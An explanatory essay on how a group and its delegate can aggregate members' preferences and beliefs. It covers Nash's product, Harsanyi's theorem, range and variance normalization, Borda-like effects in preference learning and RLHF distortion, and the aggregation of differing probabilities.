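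An advantage of the product is that its ranking of the deals doesn't depend on the units of anyone's utility. If Chen's gains counted ten times as much, the sums would become 2,400 and 1,080, and the smaller deal would now have the larger sum. Both products would be ten times as large, so the smaller deal would still have the larger product. The members therefore don't have to compare their utilities with one another.

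They do have to agree on the disagreement point. If Ana and Ben could each gain 150 credits elsewhere without a deal, their gains from the smaller deal would fall to 50 each. The product of the gains would then be 500,000 for the smaller deal and 1,428,000 for the larger one, so the larger deal would win because Ana and Ben had better alternatives. The sums of the gains would both fall by 300, so their order wouldn't change.

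The product is also harder to put into a mandate because it doesn't give a fixed exchange rate. For small changes, it works like a weighted sum in which each member's weight is 1 divided by their gain so far. After the smaller deal all gains are equal, so the group rate is 4. After the larger deal Chen has gained least, and the group rate is about 7.6. The delegate would need the formula and a record of everyone's gains.

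Multiplying members' gains also conflicts with Harsanyi's conditions. If the group multiplies expected gains, it prefers Diamond's coin toss and so violates independence. If it multiplies the gains for each outcome of the toss and then averages the products, it obeys the axioms but can go against every member's preference. For the gambles with prizes of 81 and 9 or 64 and 25, the products are 729 and 1,600, so the group again picks the second gamble, which both people like less.

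In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) tested whether adding or multiplying benefits better matches people's judgments. They asked adults in the United States to imagine that a local health department wanted feedback on three proposals, and to choose the "best compromise". Each proposal helped three groups of equal size, for instance by making medical visits cheaper. In one scenario, a proposal saved one group $1 a visit and the other two $101 each, while another saved every group $51. The unequal proposal has the larger sum (203 versus 153), but the equal one has the larger product (132,651 versus 10,201).

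Each of the four conditions had 102 participants. Participants saw the numbers alone, with one of two kinds of chart, or with both kinds. The results below are for scenarios in which the sum and the product favored different proposals. Each condition had 216 answers for these scenarios.

| | Chose the largest product | Chose the largest sum | Chose the remaining proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% | 29% |
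| With charts (range over three conditions) | 67–76% | 11–18% | 12–16% |

Participants still favored the product over the sum when they saw only a chart on which the proposal with the largest sum covered the largest area, so the charts probably didn't create the preference. Participants with no chart may have struggled with the numbers. When both rules favored the same proposal, only 42 percent of their answers picked it, compared with 64 to 76 percent with charts, and random guessing would have given 33 percent. The product also did better than a sum with a penalty for inequality and a rule that helps the worst-off group as much as possible.

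This is good evidence that people dislike compromises that leave one group with almost nothing. But the word "compromise" may suggest an even split, and participants were judging other people's gains rather than negotiating over their own. No group lost anything under any proposal, so the experiment didn't test whether people would let Ana and Ben gain by making Chen worse off.

The sum and the product may not disagree often. When each benefit could only be 1, 51 or 101, they disagreed in 162 of 19,657 possible scenarios, or 0.8 percent. When benefits could be any whole number from 1 to 101, they disagreed in 17 percent, and participants again tended to favor the product. Moore and colleagues also found that the two rules disagreed in 15 percent of cases in a dataset of moral dilemmas where various values count for or against an action.

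### An AI that acts for many people

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online essay from 2012 or earlier, applies the theorem to AI. CEV (coherent extrapolated volition) is a proposal that a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. The essay argues that such an AI should maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities, because otherwise it could make a choice that everyone thinks is worse. Adding a separate concern for equality would create this risk. Adding a rule to follow unanimous preferences would remove the risk, but the AI would then violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

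Commenters on the essay questioned whether those axioms are compatible with fair bargaining. One imagined two agents, one who wants to turn 90 percent of the universe into paperclips and another who wants to turn 90 percent into staples. If they fight, each has a 30 percent chance of winning. An AI that chose paperclips for certain would leave the staple-lover worse off than fighting. A coin toss would give each a 50 percent chance, so both should agree to it. But an AI that obeys the axioms can't prefer a coin toss to both of its possible outcomes.

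Someone suggested that the agents toss the coin first and then build an AI that pursues the winner's goal. The critic replied that this AI wouldn't represent what the agents jointly want, since they would have chosen the toss themselves. That may not matter much for a group with an ordinary delegate. Ana, Ben and Chen could toss a coin between two mandates and give the delegate the winning one, as long as the loser couldn't back out.

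Another objection is that the theorem assumes a fixed set of people with fixed preferences. If the AI also counted new people, someone could gain influence by creating many people who agreed with them, or by changing what others want. A group would face a similar problem if members could recruit allies before it set the rate.

Commenters also raised the "utility monster", a being that gets so much more utility from resources than anyone else that maximizing the sum of utilities would give it nearly everything. The essay's author replied that the AI could multiply the monster's utility by a small weight. That would work, but the theorem doesn't determine how small the weight should be.

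## Putting members' utilities on a common scale

The unit of each member's utility scale is arbitrary, so the group can't add up utilities until it chooses a normalization, a rule that fixes the units. Any such rule implies an interpersonal comparison, because it determines how large a gain for Ana makes up for a given loss to Chen.

### Range and variance

The two main normalizations both start from a menu, which is a list of possible outcomes. Range normalization sets each member's worst outcome on the menu at 0 and the best at 1:

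scaled utility = (u − u_worst) / (u_best − u_worst)

Economists call the practice of adding up these scaled utilities relative utilitarianism. Range voting, in which voters score each candidate from 0 to 1, is closely related.

Variance normalization gives every member's utilities the same spread:

scaled utility = (u − u_mean) / (standard deviation of u)

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, argue for scaling by the standard deviation to compare both people and moral theories.

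Suppose the menu contains the four combinations of 0 or 100 units of each value. Measured in units of settlement, the members' utilities are:

| Member | Neither | 100 settlement | 100 reserve | Both | Range | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 71 |
| Ben | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 300 | 112 |
| Chen | 0 | 100 | 900 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 453 |

Range normalization divides each member's utilities by the range. The group rate is the total value of a unit of reserve divided by the total value of a unit of settlement:

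(1/200 + 2/300 + 9/1,000) / (1/200 + 1/300 + 1/1,000) = 62/28 ≈ 2.21

Dividing by the standard deviations instead gives 2.05. Under either rule, the delegate accepts the outsider's offer of 5 for 1. Asking members to split 100 points between a unit of reserve and a unit of settlement is another form of range normalization, so it also gives 2.21.

The variance rule gives a lower rate because Chen's four utilities sit in pairs near the two ends of the scale, while two of Ana's are in the middle. Chen's standard deviation is therefore larger in proportion to the range, so dividing by it reduces Chen's influence more.

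A survey can measure range-scaled utilities directly by asking members what chance of getting both values, and otherwise neither, would be as good as having 100 units of reserve alone. If members' utilities follow the table, Ana would answer 50 percent, Ben 67 percent, and Chen 90 percent. These percentages are their scaled utilities for having the reserve alone.

### How the menu changes the rate

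The members' preferences are the same in every row of this table, but the group rate varies from 2.05 to 5.14.

| Menu | Group rate, range | Group rate, variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 100 units of each value, in all four combinations | 2.21 | 2.05 |
| 100 reserve only, or 100 settlement only | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| 0 or 100 reserve and 0 or 500 settlement, in all four combinations | 2.88 | 3.01 |
| No deal, or 500 settlement for 100 reserve | 3.80 | 3.80 |
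| No deal, 500 for 100, or 100 for 100 | 3.00 | 3.13 |
| No deal, 500 for 100, or 900 for 100 | 5.14 | 4.87 |
| The same, with 900 for 100 listed twice | 5.14 | 5.07 |

When the only outcomes are all reserve and all settlement, Ana is indifferent between them, so her range is zero and neither formula works for her. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, give such a person a utility of 0 for everything, which removes Ana from the sum. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave the person's utilities unscaled, because those utilities can't affect the choice. Ana's utilities can't affect a choice between these two outcomes, but they can affect a rate that the delegate will use for other deals. If they stay in the sum unscaled, the group rate is 1.02 instead of 2.78.

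A tiny preference has a similar effect. If Ana's rate were 1.01 instead of 1, her range would be 1 unit of settlement, compared with 100 for Ben and 800 for Chen. Normalization would give her faint preference the same range as theirs, and the group rate would fall from 2.78 to 1.03. Surveys can't measure rates precisely enough for such a menu to be reliable.

Anyone who can add options to the menu can change the rate. Suppose the group starts with two options, no deal and the current offer, which give a rate of 3.8. Chen asks the group to include a sale at 900 for 100, which the outsider would never agree to. Chen is indifferent between that sale and no deal, so Chen's range stays at 400, but Ana's range doubles to 800 and Ben's rises from 300 to 700. Ana's and Ben's gains from the real offer are now smaller relative to their ranges, so the range rule gives a rate of 5.14 and the delegate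 turns the offer down.

The outsider can do the opposite by adding an offer of 100 for 100. All three members think it is worse than the current offer, but adding it doubles Chen's range and lowers the group rate to 3.

Chen's imaginary sale initially has little effect under the variance rule, which gives a rate of 4.87. But the rule depends on how many outcomes fall in each part of the scale, so listing nearly the same sale twice pushes the rate above 5. Duplicates don't affect range normalization because they don't change anyone's best or worst outcome.

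### Narrow and broad menus

A narrow normalization rescales utilities for each decision, using only the options available at the time. With two options, every member who isn't indifferent gives one full point to the option they prefer, so range normalization becomes a majority vote. In the running example, Ben is always on the winning side, so the delegate accepts any offer above Ben's rate of 2.

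When more values are involved, narrow methods can produce cyclic rankings. Suppose one member ranks three deals A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. When the deals are compared two at a time, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that any narrow method of this kind can produce such cycles.

They prefer a broad normalization, which scales utilities over all the decisions that might arise, weighted by how likely each was at the outset. A broad menu also lets some decisions matter more to one person than to another. Suppose it includes a proposed harbor worth 800 units of settlement to Ana and nothing to the others. Under the range rule, Ana's range grows from 200 to 1,000, so her influence over reserves shrinks, and the group rate rises from 2.21 to about 3.1. Ana still has as much influence as Chen over the whole menu, but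 more of her influence is now over the harbor.

The disadvantage is that nobody knows all the decisions that might arise or how likely they are. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept this because they are looking for the correct standard, not a practical procedure. A group that needs a mandate has to use a rough list of possible decisions. It can reduce the scope for manipulation by agreeing on the list before offers arrive, then checking whether plausible additions would change any decisions.

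### What the axioms assume

Harsanyi's theorem requires a weighted sum of members' utilities but does not specify the weights. Several later theorems add conditions that lead to range normalization with equal weights, which raises the question of whether a group should accept those conditions.

Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, weakened the axioms behind Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem and showed that only relative utilitarianism satisfies the weakened axioms. Arrow had required that a group's choice between two options not depend on what members think of any others. Dhillon and Mertens argue that a group must drop this requirement to learn how strongly people prefer one option to another, because preferences can reveal strength only through comparisons with further options. According to the online essay *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, no normalization that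 respects unanimous preferences can satisfy Arrow's requirement unless one person dictates the result.

Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, derive the same rule more simply. They imagine a planner who respects unanimous preferences, and they look at how much of a chance of one person's best outcome the planner would give up to increase another person's chance of theirs. In both cases the alternative is that person's worst outcome. Three further axioms make this trade one for one:

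- Separability requires that the trade between Ana and Ben depend only on their preferences. The planner can't give Chen extra weight for being in a minority.
- Invariance requires that the trade stay the same if members change their minds only about redundant options, which everyone regards as equivalent to lotteries over the remaining options. This stops the planner from giving less weight to people with "bad taste".
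- Anonymity requires that the planner treat everyone alike.

Börgers and Choo use these axioms to describe how a planner might behave, and take no position on whether a planner should behave that way. A group that wants to protect minorities could reasonably reject separability.

In *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, Karni and Weymark (2024) need to add only one condition to Harsanyi's. If two members have opposite and equally strong preferences between two lotteries, and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent too. In a weighted sum, one member's gain can cancel the other's equal loss only if their weights are equal.

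The proof is short because Karni and Weymark measure strength of preference on the 0–1 scale from the start. The axiom requires equal disagreements to cancel out, but by using this scale the group has already decided which disagreements count as equal. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their arguments for the scale are contentious, and that it treats people as equally capable of well-being even if they aren't.

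Both this theorem and Börgers and Choo's need lotteries that matter to only one member at a time, so they apply to Ana, Ben and Chen only if the lotteries include private credits.

Peitler and Schlag focus on which outcomes the menu should include. They use an example from the economist David Pearce with two plans for five children. Under the first plan, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies. Under the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth survives. A vote favors the first plan by four to one. If the menu also includes, for each of the other four children, an outcome in which that child dies, an extra toy becomes a tiny fraction of each child's scale, and the second plan wins.

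Peitler and Schlag therefore offer two versions of range normalization, each derived from a different relaxation of Arrow's conditions. One scales utilities over the currently feasible options, and the other over everything possible in the setting. They recommend the first for bargaining, where fairness depends on what the parties can achieve together, and the second for policymakers, who face a series of decisions and should be consistent. They also warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice.

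A delegate's mandate is like policy in this respect, because it has to cover offers nobody has seen. But for a single negotiation among the members, Peitler and Schlag would exclude any outcome that leaves a member worse off than the disagreement point. Chen could then block the sale of 100 units of reserve. Of the two road deals that benefit everyone, their rule narrowly favors 400 units of settlement for 40 of reserve, which scores 2.20, over 200 units of settlement with no loss of reserve, which scores 2.18. Adding up credits also favors the larger deal, but Nash's product favors the smaller one.

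### The case for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues judge normalizations by whether they give everyone "equal say". They mostly discuss moral theories that one person finds plausible, but they think the argument applies to people too.

Two simpler rules can be rejected because they give people with opposite preferences unequal influence. One equalizes the distance from each person's worst outcome to their average, and the other equalizes the distance from their average to their best. For example, one person might think that most options are good and a few are terrible, while another has exactly the opposite preferences. Each rule gives one of them more influence, though their preferences differ only in direction. Equalizing the range or the variance gives both the same influence.

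Range normalization also fails, because it can let a theory held with very little confidence decide what someone should do. Suppose Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the best outcome is ten billion happy lives and the worst is ten billion lives of agony. She has 1 percent confidence in an absolute theory, which sorts all acts into permissible and forbidden, and forbids lying. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. Range normalization makes lying as bad on the absolute theory as the worst outcome is on the utilitarian one. Saving a few lives covers only a tiny part of the utilitarian scale, so range normalization implies that she should tell the truth, even if her confidence in the absolute theory is far below 1 percent.

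The same thing could happen if Chen considered all sales of reserves equally forbidden and everything else equally acceptable. Every proposed sale would lower Chen's utility by a full point, while a member who reserved the ends of the scale for rare disasters and triumphs would have little influence over ordinary deals. Variance normalization reduces this gap because a scale with only two levels has a large spread.

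Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal definitions of equal say. They can derive variance normalization from reasonable assumptions under both, but range normalization under only one. They call their conclusion tentative. Variance depends on how likely each outcome is, so members who disagree about the probabilities must first agree on a common set. For the menus in the running example, switching between range and variance changes the group rate by less than 0.3, while changing the menu can more than double it.

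### Equal influence and unequal feeling

One objection to any of these rules is that some people care more than others. If Ana has a mild interest in land use and Chen has devoted a lifetime to it, giving them equal scales discards a difference that the group ought to know about.

The original scale sometimes contains useful information. *Rational Bargaining* (2026) gives the example of an item that one person values at $100 and another at $50. It seems reasonable to give the item to the first person, but a rule that ignores the units treats the case as if both valued it at $50. The credits in the running example provide the same kind of information, and adding them up gives a group rate of 4.

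But measuring utility by willingness to pay is also a choice of scale. Peitler and Schlag describe a monopolist who can charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge both groups $30. Consumer surplus is the amount buyers would have paid beyond the price.

| | Students' surplus | Adults' surplus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prices | $10,000 | $61,250 | $71,250 |
| Same price | $2,500 | $80,000 | $82,500 |

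Total surplus in dollars is higher when everyone pays the same price. If the product were free, students would have a surplus of $40,000 and adults $245,000. Moving from separate prices to a single price lowers the students' surplus from 0.25 to 0.06 of their maximum and raises the adults' from 0.25 to 0.33 of theirs. With equal numbers of students and adults, range normalization therefore favors separate prices. Under a single price, adults could compensate students and leave both groups better off, but such payments rarely happen in markets.

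Supporters of equal scales can accept that people differ. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible aims of a normalization: to describe how people's feelings really compare, to give people equal influence whatever the true comparison is, or to provide a basis for agreement when there is no true comparison. The objection that people differ applies only to the first aim. Karni and Weymark likewise treat equal capacity for well-being as an ethical principle rather than a measured fact.

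Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mention the complaint that nobody can be unfair to a moral theory. That complaint doesn't apply to people, so the case for equal influence is stronger for Ana, Ben and Chen than for competing theories in one person's head. Giving members equal influence is still a decision about fairness, so the group shouldn't present the resulting rate as proof that a deal does the most good. If members believe that Chen would suffer far more than the others, they have a reason not to give everyone equal influence.

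### When pooled data choose the scale

A group can also adopt a scale without noticing, when someone pools all the members' answers and trains one model on them to predict which of two options people will choose. The usual training method gives each option a single score, as though all the answers came from one person.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that if the training data cover all pairs of options equally, the model's scores rank the options by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an option wins. This count equals the option's average percentile in the members' own rankings. Each member's scale therefore runs from 0 to 1, as in range normalization, but an option's place on it depends on how many options the member ranks lower, not on how much worse they are.

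The group rate then depends on which offers the survey includes. Suppose members compare keeping 100 units of reserve with many possible sales, at prices spread evenly from 0 to 600 units of settlement. Ana prefers keeping the reserve to a sixth of the sales, Ben to a third and Chen to all of them, an average of half. Each member also prefers a sale for 300 to about half of the other sales, so the model gives that sale the same score as keeping the reserve, and the group rate is 3 units of settlement per unit of reserve.

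If the prices run up to 900, the same calculation gives a rate of 4. If 90 percent of the sales are priced between 500 and 600, perhaps because the surveyor focused on realistic offers, the rate is about 5.3 and the delegate rejects the outsider's offer. Tarsney (2019) raises a similar objection to using the Borda count for moral uncertainty, and doubts that any natural way of counting options would avoid it.

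Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate how comparisons lose the strength of people's preferences with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most users have high incomes and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US program for low-income students. The few who need the grant care about it a great deal, but the chatbot learns to mention it less. More data wouldn't help, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons from a mixed group aren't always enough to identify the option with the highest average utility.

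They also tested a model that estimates a range of scores for each response instead of one score. The training data combined separate ratings of how helpful and how harmless chatbot responses were. On prompts designed to elicit a harmful response, an ordinary model trained on both kinds of ratings preferred the harmful response 25 percent of the time. The new model did so 13 percent of the time when it judged responses by the low end of their ranges, with slightly lower accuracy on helpfulness (66 versus 68 percent). For a group, the same approach could show where members disagree before anyone turns their answers into a single rate.

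Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average utility such training can lose. They call the loss distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by what the method achieves, in the worst case. Each person's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and people choose by a logit model in which a higher β means that they more reliably pick what they like better. If each person answers one question and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

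(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

With β at 5, this is about 2.5. To see why, suppose a fifth of the people give one option a utility of 1 and all others 0. The rest give that option 0 and every other option 0.1. The minority almost always chooses its favorite, and the majority chooses against that option only 62 percent of the time, so the option wins about half of its comparisons. The other options also win about half of theirs, so the minority's favorite can't be distinguished from them using the data. But its average utility is 0.20, which is 2.5 times the others' average of 0.08.

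Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chatbots, can do much worse than this limit. Developers usually keep the trained model close to its original behavior, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. The distortion can even be unlimited if some pairs are compared more often than others. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a mixture of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other permitted mixture. Its distortion never exceeds the limit in the formula, no matter how developers choose the pairs.

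These results are worst cases for the average over everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) covers guarantees for groups of people. Averaging members' utilities also assumes that they are already on a common scale. In a logit model, careless answers look like weak preferences.

Ana, Ben and Chen can avoid most of these problems by fitting a separate model to each member's answers before they choose a menu and a normalization. A company with millions of anonymous users who have each answered one question can't do this.

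## Separating disagreements about facts from disagreements about values

A member's answer about a deal depends on how much they value each possible result and how likely they think it is. Suppose Chen asks for 9 units of promised settlement per unit of reserve because Chen expects the outsider to build only half of what it promises. Chen's rate for settlement that actually gets built is then 4.5. A binding guarantee would lead Chen to accept the offer of 5 for 1, but it would make no difference if Chen wanted 9 units actually built.

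Differing beliefs can also have the opposite effect and make members agree on a deal that leaves the group worse off.

### A deal that both members want for opposite reasons

Suppose Ana and Chen share a valley that is part settlement and part reserve. The valley as it is now is worth 0.6 to each of them on the group's common utility scale. An outsider offers to redevelop it after a survey of the ground. If the ground is dry, the whole valley becomes a town, which is worth 1 to Ana and 0 to Chen. If it is wet, the whole valley becomes a reserve, which is worth 0 to Ana and 1 to Chen. Ana is 90 percent sure that the ground is dry, and Chen is 90 percent sure that it is wet.

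| | Ana | Chen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Deal, if the ground is dry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Deal, if the ground is wet | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Deal, as each member expects it to turn out | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

Ana and Chen both want the deal, because each expects 0.9 from it instead of 0.6. But the deal lowers their total from 1.2 to 1, whatever the survey finds. Their expectations add up to 1.8 only because they disagree about whether the ground is dry, and they can't both be right. If they both used the same probability p for dry ground, Ana would expect p and Chen would expect 1 − p, which add up to 1.

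In *Aggregation of Bayesian preferences*, Ceron and Vergopoulos (2017) describe this kind of case as a conflict between the Pareto condition and statewise dominance, which favors an option that is better for the group however the facts turn out. A delegate who follows the members' preferences signs the valley deal, but one who adds up their utilities refuses it.

The refusal depends on how much weight each member gets. If Ana had 70 percent of the weight, the deal would score 0.7 on dry ground and 0.3 on wet ground, compared with 0.6 for no deal. The group would then have to decide how likely dry ground is.

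### Why the group can't satisfy every condition

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that members agree on probabilities. Two later results show what goes wrong when they don't.

In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered a group that derives its beliefs only from members' beliefs and its values only from members' values, and then maximizes expected utility. They also required the group to adopt any belief that all members share, and never to choose an option if every member prefers another. They proved that such a group must take its beliefs from a single member.

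*Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (Mongin, 1995) assumes that the members and the group all obey Savage's axioms, which imply that a person maximizes expected utility using their own probabilities. If the group must prefer whatever every member strictly prefers, its probabilities or its utilities have to match one member's. A stronger Pareto condition, which also covers cases where some members are indifferent, rules out every group preference. Both conclusions assume that members' beliefs and values differ enough. If one member's probabilities or utilities are a mixture of the others', a compromise may satisfy the conditions.

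The valley shows where the problem comes from. Suppose the status quo were worth just under 0.9 to each member instead of 0.6. Both would still want the deal, so the Pareto condition would require the group to want it too. If w is Ana's share of the weight and p is the group's probability of dry ground, the deal scores

w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

If p lies between the members' probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, this score reaches 0.9 only when w = 1 and p = 0.9, or when w = 0 and p = 0.1. The group can therefore approve every deal of this kind only if it copies one member's beliefs and ignores the other member's utility.

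The group could instead add up the utilities that members themselves expect, which gives the deal 1.8. According to *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021), Chambers and Hayashi showed that a group can keep the full Pareto condition if its values may depend on the facts. But Ana's utility would then count nine times as much as Chen's if the ground were dry, and a ninth as much if it were wet. With exchange rates of 1 for Ana and 9 for Chen, the group rate would be 1.8 on dry ground and 8.2 on wet ground. Members whose predictions came true would gain influence over what the group wants, which is hard to justify if the survey has nothing to do with the value of reserves.

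### Spurious unanimity

Mongin (2015) argues in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, an essay from 1997, that a group has no duty to follow members who agree for conflicting reasons. His example is a poor country that could build a bridge to a richer, fast-changing neighbor. Some citizens think the bridge will end their country's traditional way of life, and want it to. The rest think their country is too small to attract much attention, so the bridge will make life a little easier without threatening traditions they value. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organization is willing to pay for it.

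Mongin argues that the organization needs a reason to build the bridge, and that a preference alone isn't one. It therefore has to look at the citizens' reasons, but these contradict each other, and the Pareto condition doesn't determine which to accept. The organization may still decide to build the bridge, but only by judging that one side is right.

Mongin extends the argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One side wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second, but each will put up with the effect it dislikes. He thinks this agreement doesn't bind the organization either. If he is right, agreement also has no special authority in a moral trade like Victoria and Paul's, where each side accepts the package for a different part of it.

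In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014) draw the line between tastes and beliefs instead. They compare two people who swap an apple for a banana with two people who bet on the price of oil. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but tastes can't be wrong, whereas the chance of expensive oil can't be both two thirds and one third. This distinction suits a group with a delegate better, because its members bargain in order to exchange things they value differently.

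### Narrower versions of the Pareto condition

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel. Each scores victory at 1, death at −5 and no duel at 0, so he prefers to fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than 5 in 6. Both want to fight because each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win.

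Their solution is to apply the Pareto condition only when members agree on the probability of everything that affects the result. They prove that the group's utilities must then be a linear combination of the members' utilities, and its probabilities a linear combination of their probabilities. Ana and Chen disagree about the ground, so their agreement doesn't bind the group, and with equal weights the valley deal loses by 1 to 1.2. If a fair coin instead of a survey decided the valley's future, the condition would apply, but both members would then expect 0.5 and turn the deal down.

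The no-betting test from 2014 checks whether a single belief could justify the deal to everyone it affects. The valley deal fails because Ana would need the chance of dry ground to be above 60 percent, while Chen would need it to be below 40 percent. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable belief exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the affected members, their weighted total rises in at least one possible case. The valley deal doesn't meet this condition, because with equal weights the total falls in both cases.

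This test still allows some deals between people who disagree. In another of their examples, Agnes gives her start-up a 90 percent chance of success and Barry, an investor, gives it 30 percent. He puts up $1 million in return for half of the profit. Both would want this deal if they shared Agnes's belief, because its purpose is to move the risk to someone who can bear it. The test also has the practical advantage of requiring information about members' utilities but not about their actual beliefs.

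However, the belief that justifies a deal under the no-betting test may be badly mistaken, or one that nobody holds. *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs* (Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues, 2014) proposes a stricter test, under which every member must prefer the deal according to every member's beliefs. *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a country that could install an expensive system to protect its fish from predators that arrive if the sea warms by 3 degrees. The fishing industry expects 4 degrees and wants the system. The technology industry expects only 2 degrees but wants the contract. Both would want the system if they expected 4 degrees, so it passes the no-betting test. It fails the stricter test because the fishing industry would not want it at 2 degrees, when it would only reduce the catch.

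Even a probability that all members agree on can mislead a group. Mongin imagines an urn with a few white balls among many black ones. Say one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it privately and put it back. Someone then asks each of them how likely it is that together they drew an even number of white balls, counting zero as even. Anyone who drew a white ball will answer 10 percent, because the number is even only if the other person also drew a white ball. But if both answer 10 percent, both must have drawn white balls, so the number is certainly even.

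Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, criticize the 2004 condition for a similar reason, since members may agree on a probability only because each has seen different evidence. They treat the group's values as an ethical problem and its beliefs as a factual one, and use a separate condition for each:

- For values, the group follows unanimous preferences about gambles on events whose probabilities people with very different beliefs would nearly agree on, such as the spin of a roulette wheel. This leads to a weighted sum of utilities but puts no limits on the group's beliefs.
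- For beliefs, the group follows unanimous preferences between options with two possible results that all members rank the same way. This keeps the group's probabilities within the range of the members' probabilities.

Neither condition applies to the valley deal, because the members disagree about the ground and rank the town and the reserve in opposite orders. The group can therefore add up its members' utilities and refuse the deal.

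Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, consider members who are unsure of their own probabilities. In their example, two politicians can keep the status quo, which is worth 0 to each, or adopt a reform that gives one of them 30 and the other −70. Who gains depends on an event, and both politicians think its probability could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent. Neither will judge the status quo to be at least as good as the reform, because each expects to gain 10 from the reform at the probability most favorable to them. If the group had to withhold judgment whenever all its members did, it couldn't make that judgment either, even though the reform loses 40 in total whatever happens.

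This is spurious unanimity between people with identical beliefs. Kurata and Nakamura therefore require the group to follow its members' shared hesitation only when they rank the relevant outcomes the same way. Ana and Chen rank them differently, so the group can again refuse the valley deal.

The approaches differ in how bad the status quo must be before they support the valley deal:

| Test | Supports the deal if the status quo is worth less than this to each member |
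|---|---|
| Both members prefer it under their own beliefs | 0.9 |
| Some common belief would make both prefer it | 0.5 |
| It has the higher total, with equal weights and any group belief | 0.5 |
| Both prefer it under each other's beliefs too | 0.1 |

At 0.6, only the original Pareto condition supports the deal. The strictest test seems too strict for a group that accepts adding up utilities. If the status quo were worth 0.4 to each member, the deal would raise the total from 0.8 to 1 whatever the survey found, but it would still fail this test.

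### The case for letting members bet

Some theorists reject the distinction between tastes and beliefs. Savage derived a person's probabilities and utilities together from their choices, so one can treat both as parts of a formula that describes those choices. On this view, Ana's confidence about the ground deserves the same respect as her taste for towns. Dietrich cites Sprumont as a defender of such a position. Gilboa and colleagues accept that the position is coherent, but reply that people ask experts about probabilities and not about what tastes to have.

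Members might also know more about the facts than whoever overrules them. It also isn't always clear that a deal is just a bet. Gilboa and Samuelson argue in *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity* that the no-betting test may be too narrow for people without precise probabilities.

Mongin leaves some room for members to decide for themselves. He distinguishes a unanimous preference from a unanimous decision, which can have democratic authority whatever the voters' reasons were. If Ana and Chen hear each other's reasons and still vote to sign, the delegate has better grounds to sign than if both had only ticked a box in a survey. Similarly, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler argue only that the gentlemen's agreement doesn't justify the duel, not that the duel should be forbidden.

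But members who want to bet don't need the valley deal. Suppose Ana and Chen keep the valley as it is and bet private credits worth 0.4 on the survey. The winner ends up with 1 and the loser with 0.2. Each expects 0.92, more than the 0.9 they expect from the deal, and the total stays at 1.2. The winner does as well as under the deal, and the loser does better. A private bet also doesn't involve Ben, whereas a deal that the delegate signs commits the whole group.

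### Combining members' probabilities

The valley deal fails with equal weights whatever the group believes, but most decisions depend on the probability the delegate uses. The simplest method is to average members' probabilities. Dietrich shows that this can make a group's decision depend on whether it averages before or after learning new information.

In his version of the duel, one gentleman doesn't mind dying, and the group's utility is 0.5 if the first man wins and −2 if the second does. The second man might be stronger or have a better weapon. Both men then learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon.

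| Method | Chance that the first man wins | Group's expected utility from the duel |
|---|---|---|
| Average the old probabilities, then update | 83% | 0.08 |
| Update each man's probabilities, then average | 72% | −0.19 |
| Geometric pooling, in either order | 80% | 0.01 |

Geometric pooling multiplies the n members' probabilities for each possibility, takes the nth root, and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent. Dietrich proves that it is the only continuous method that preserves unanimous beliefs and gives the same answer in either order.

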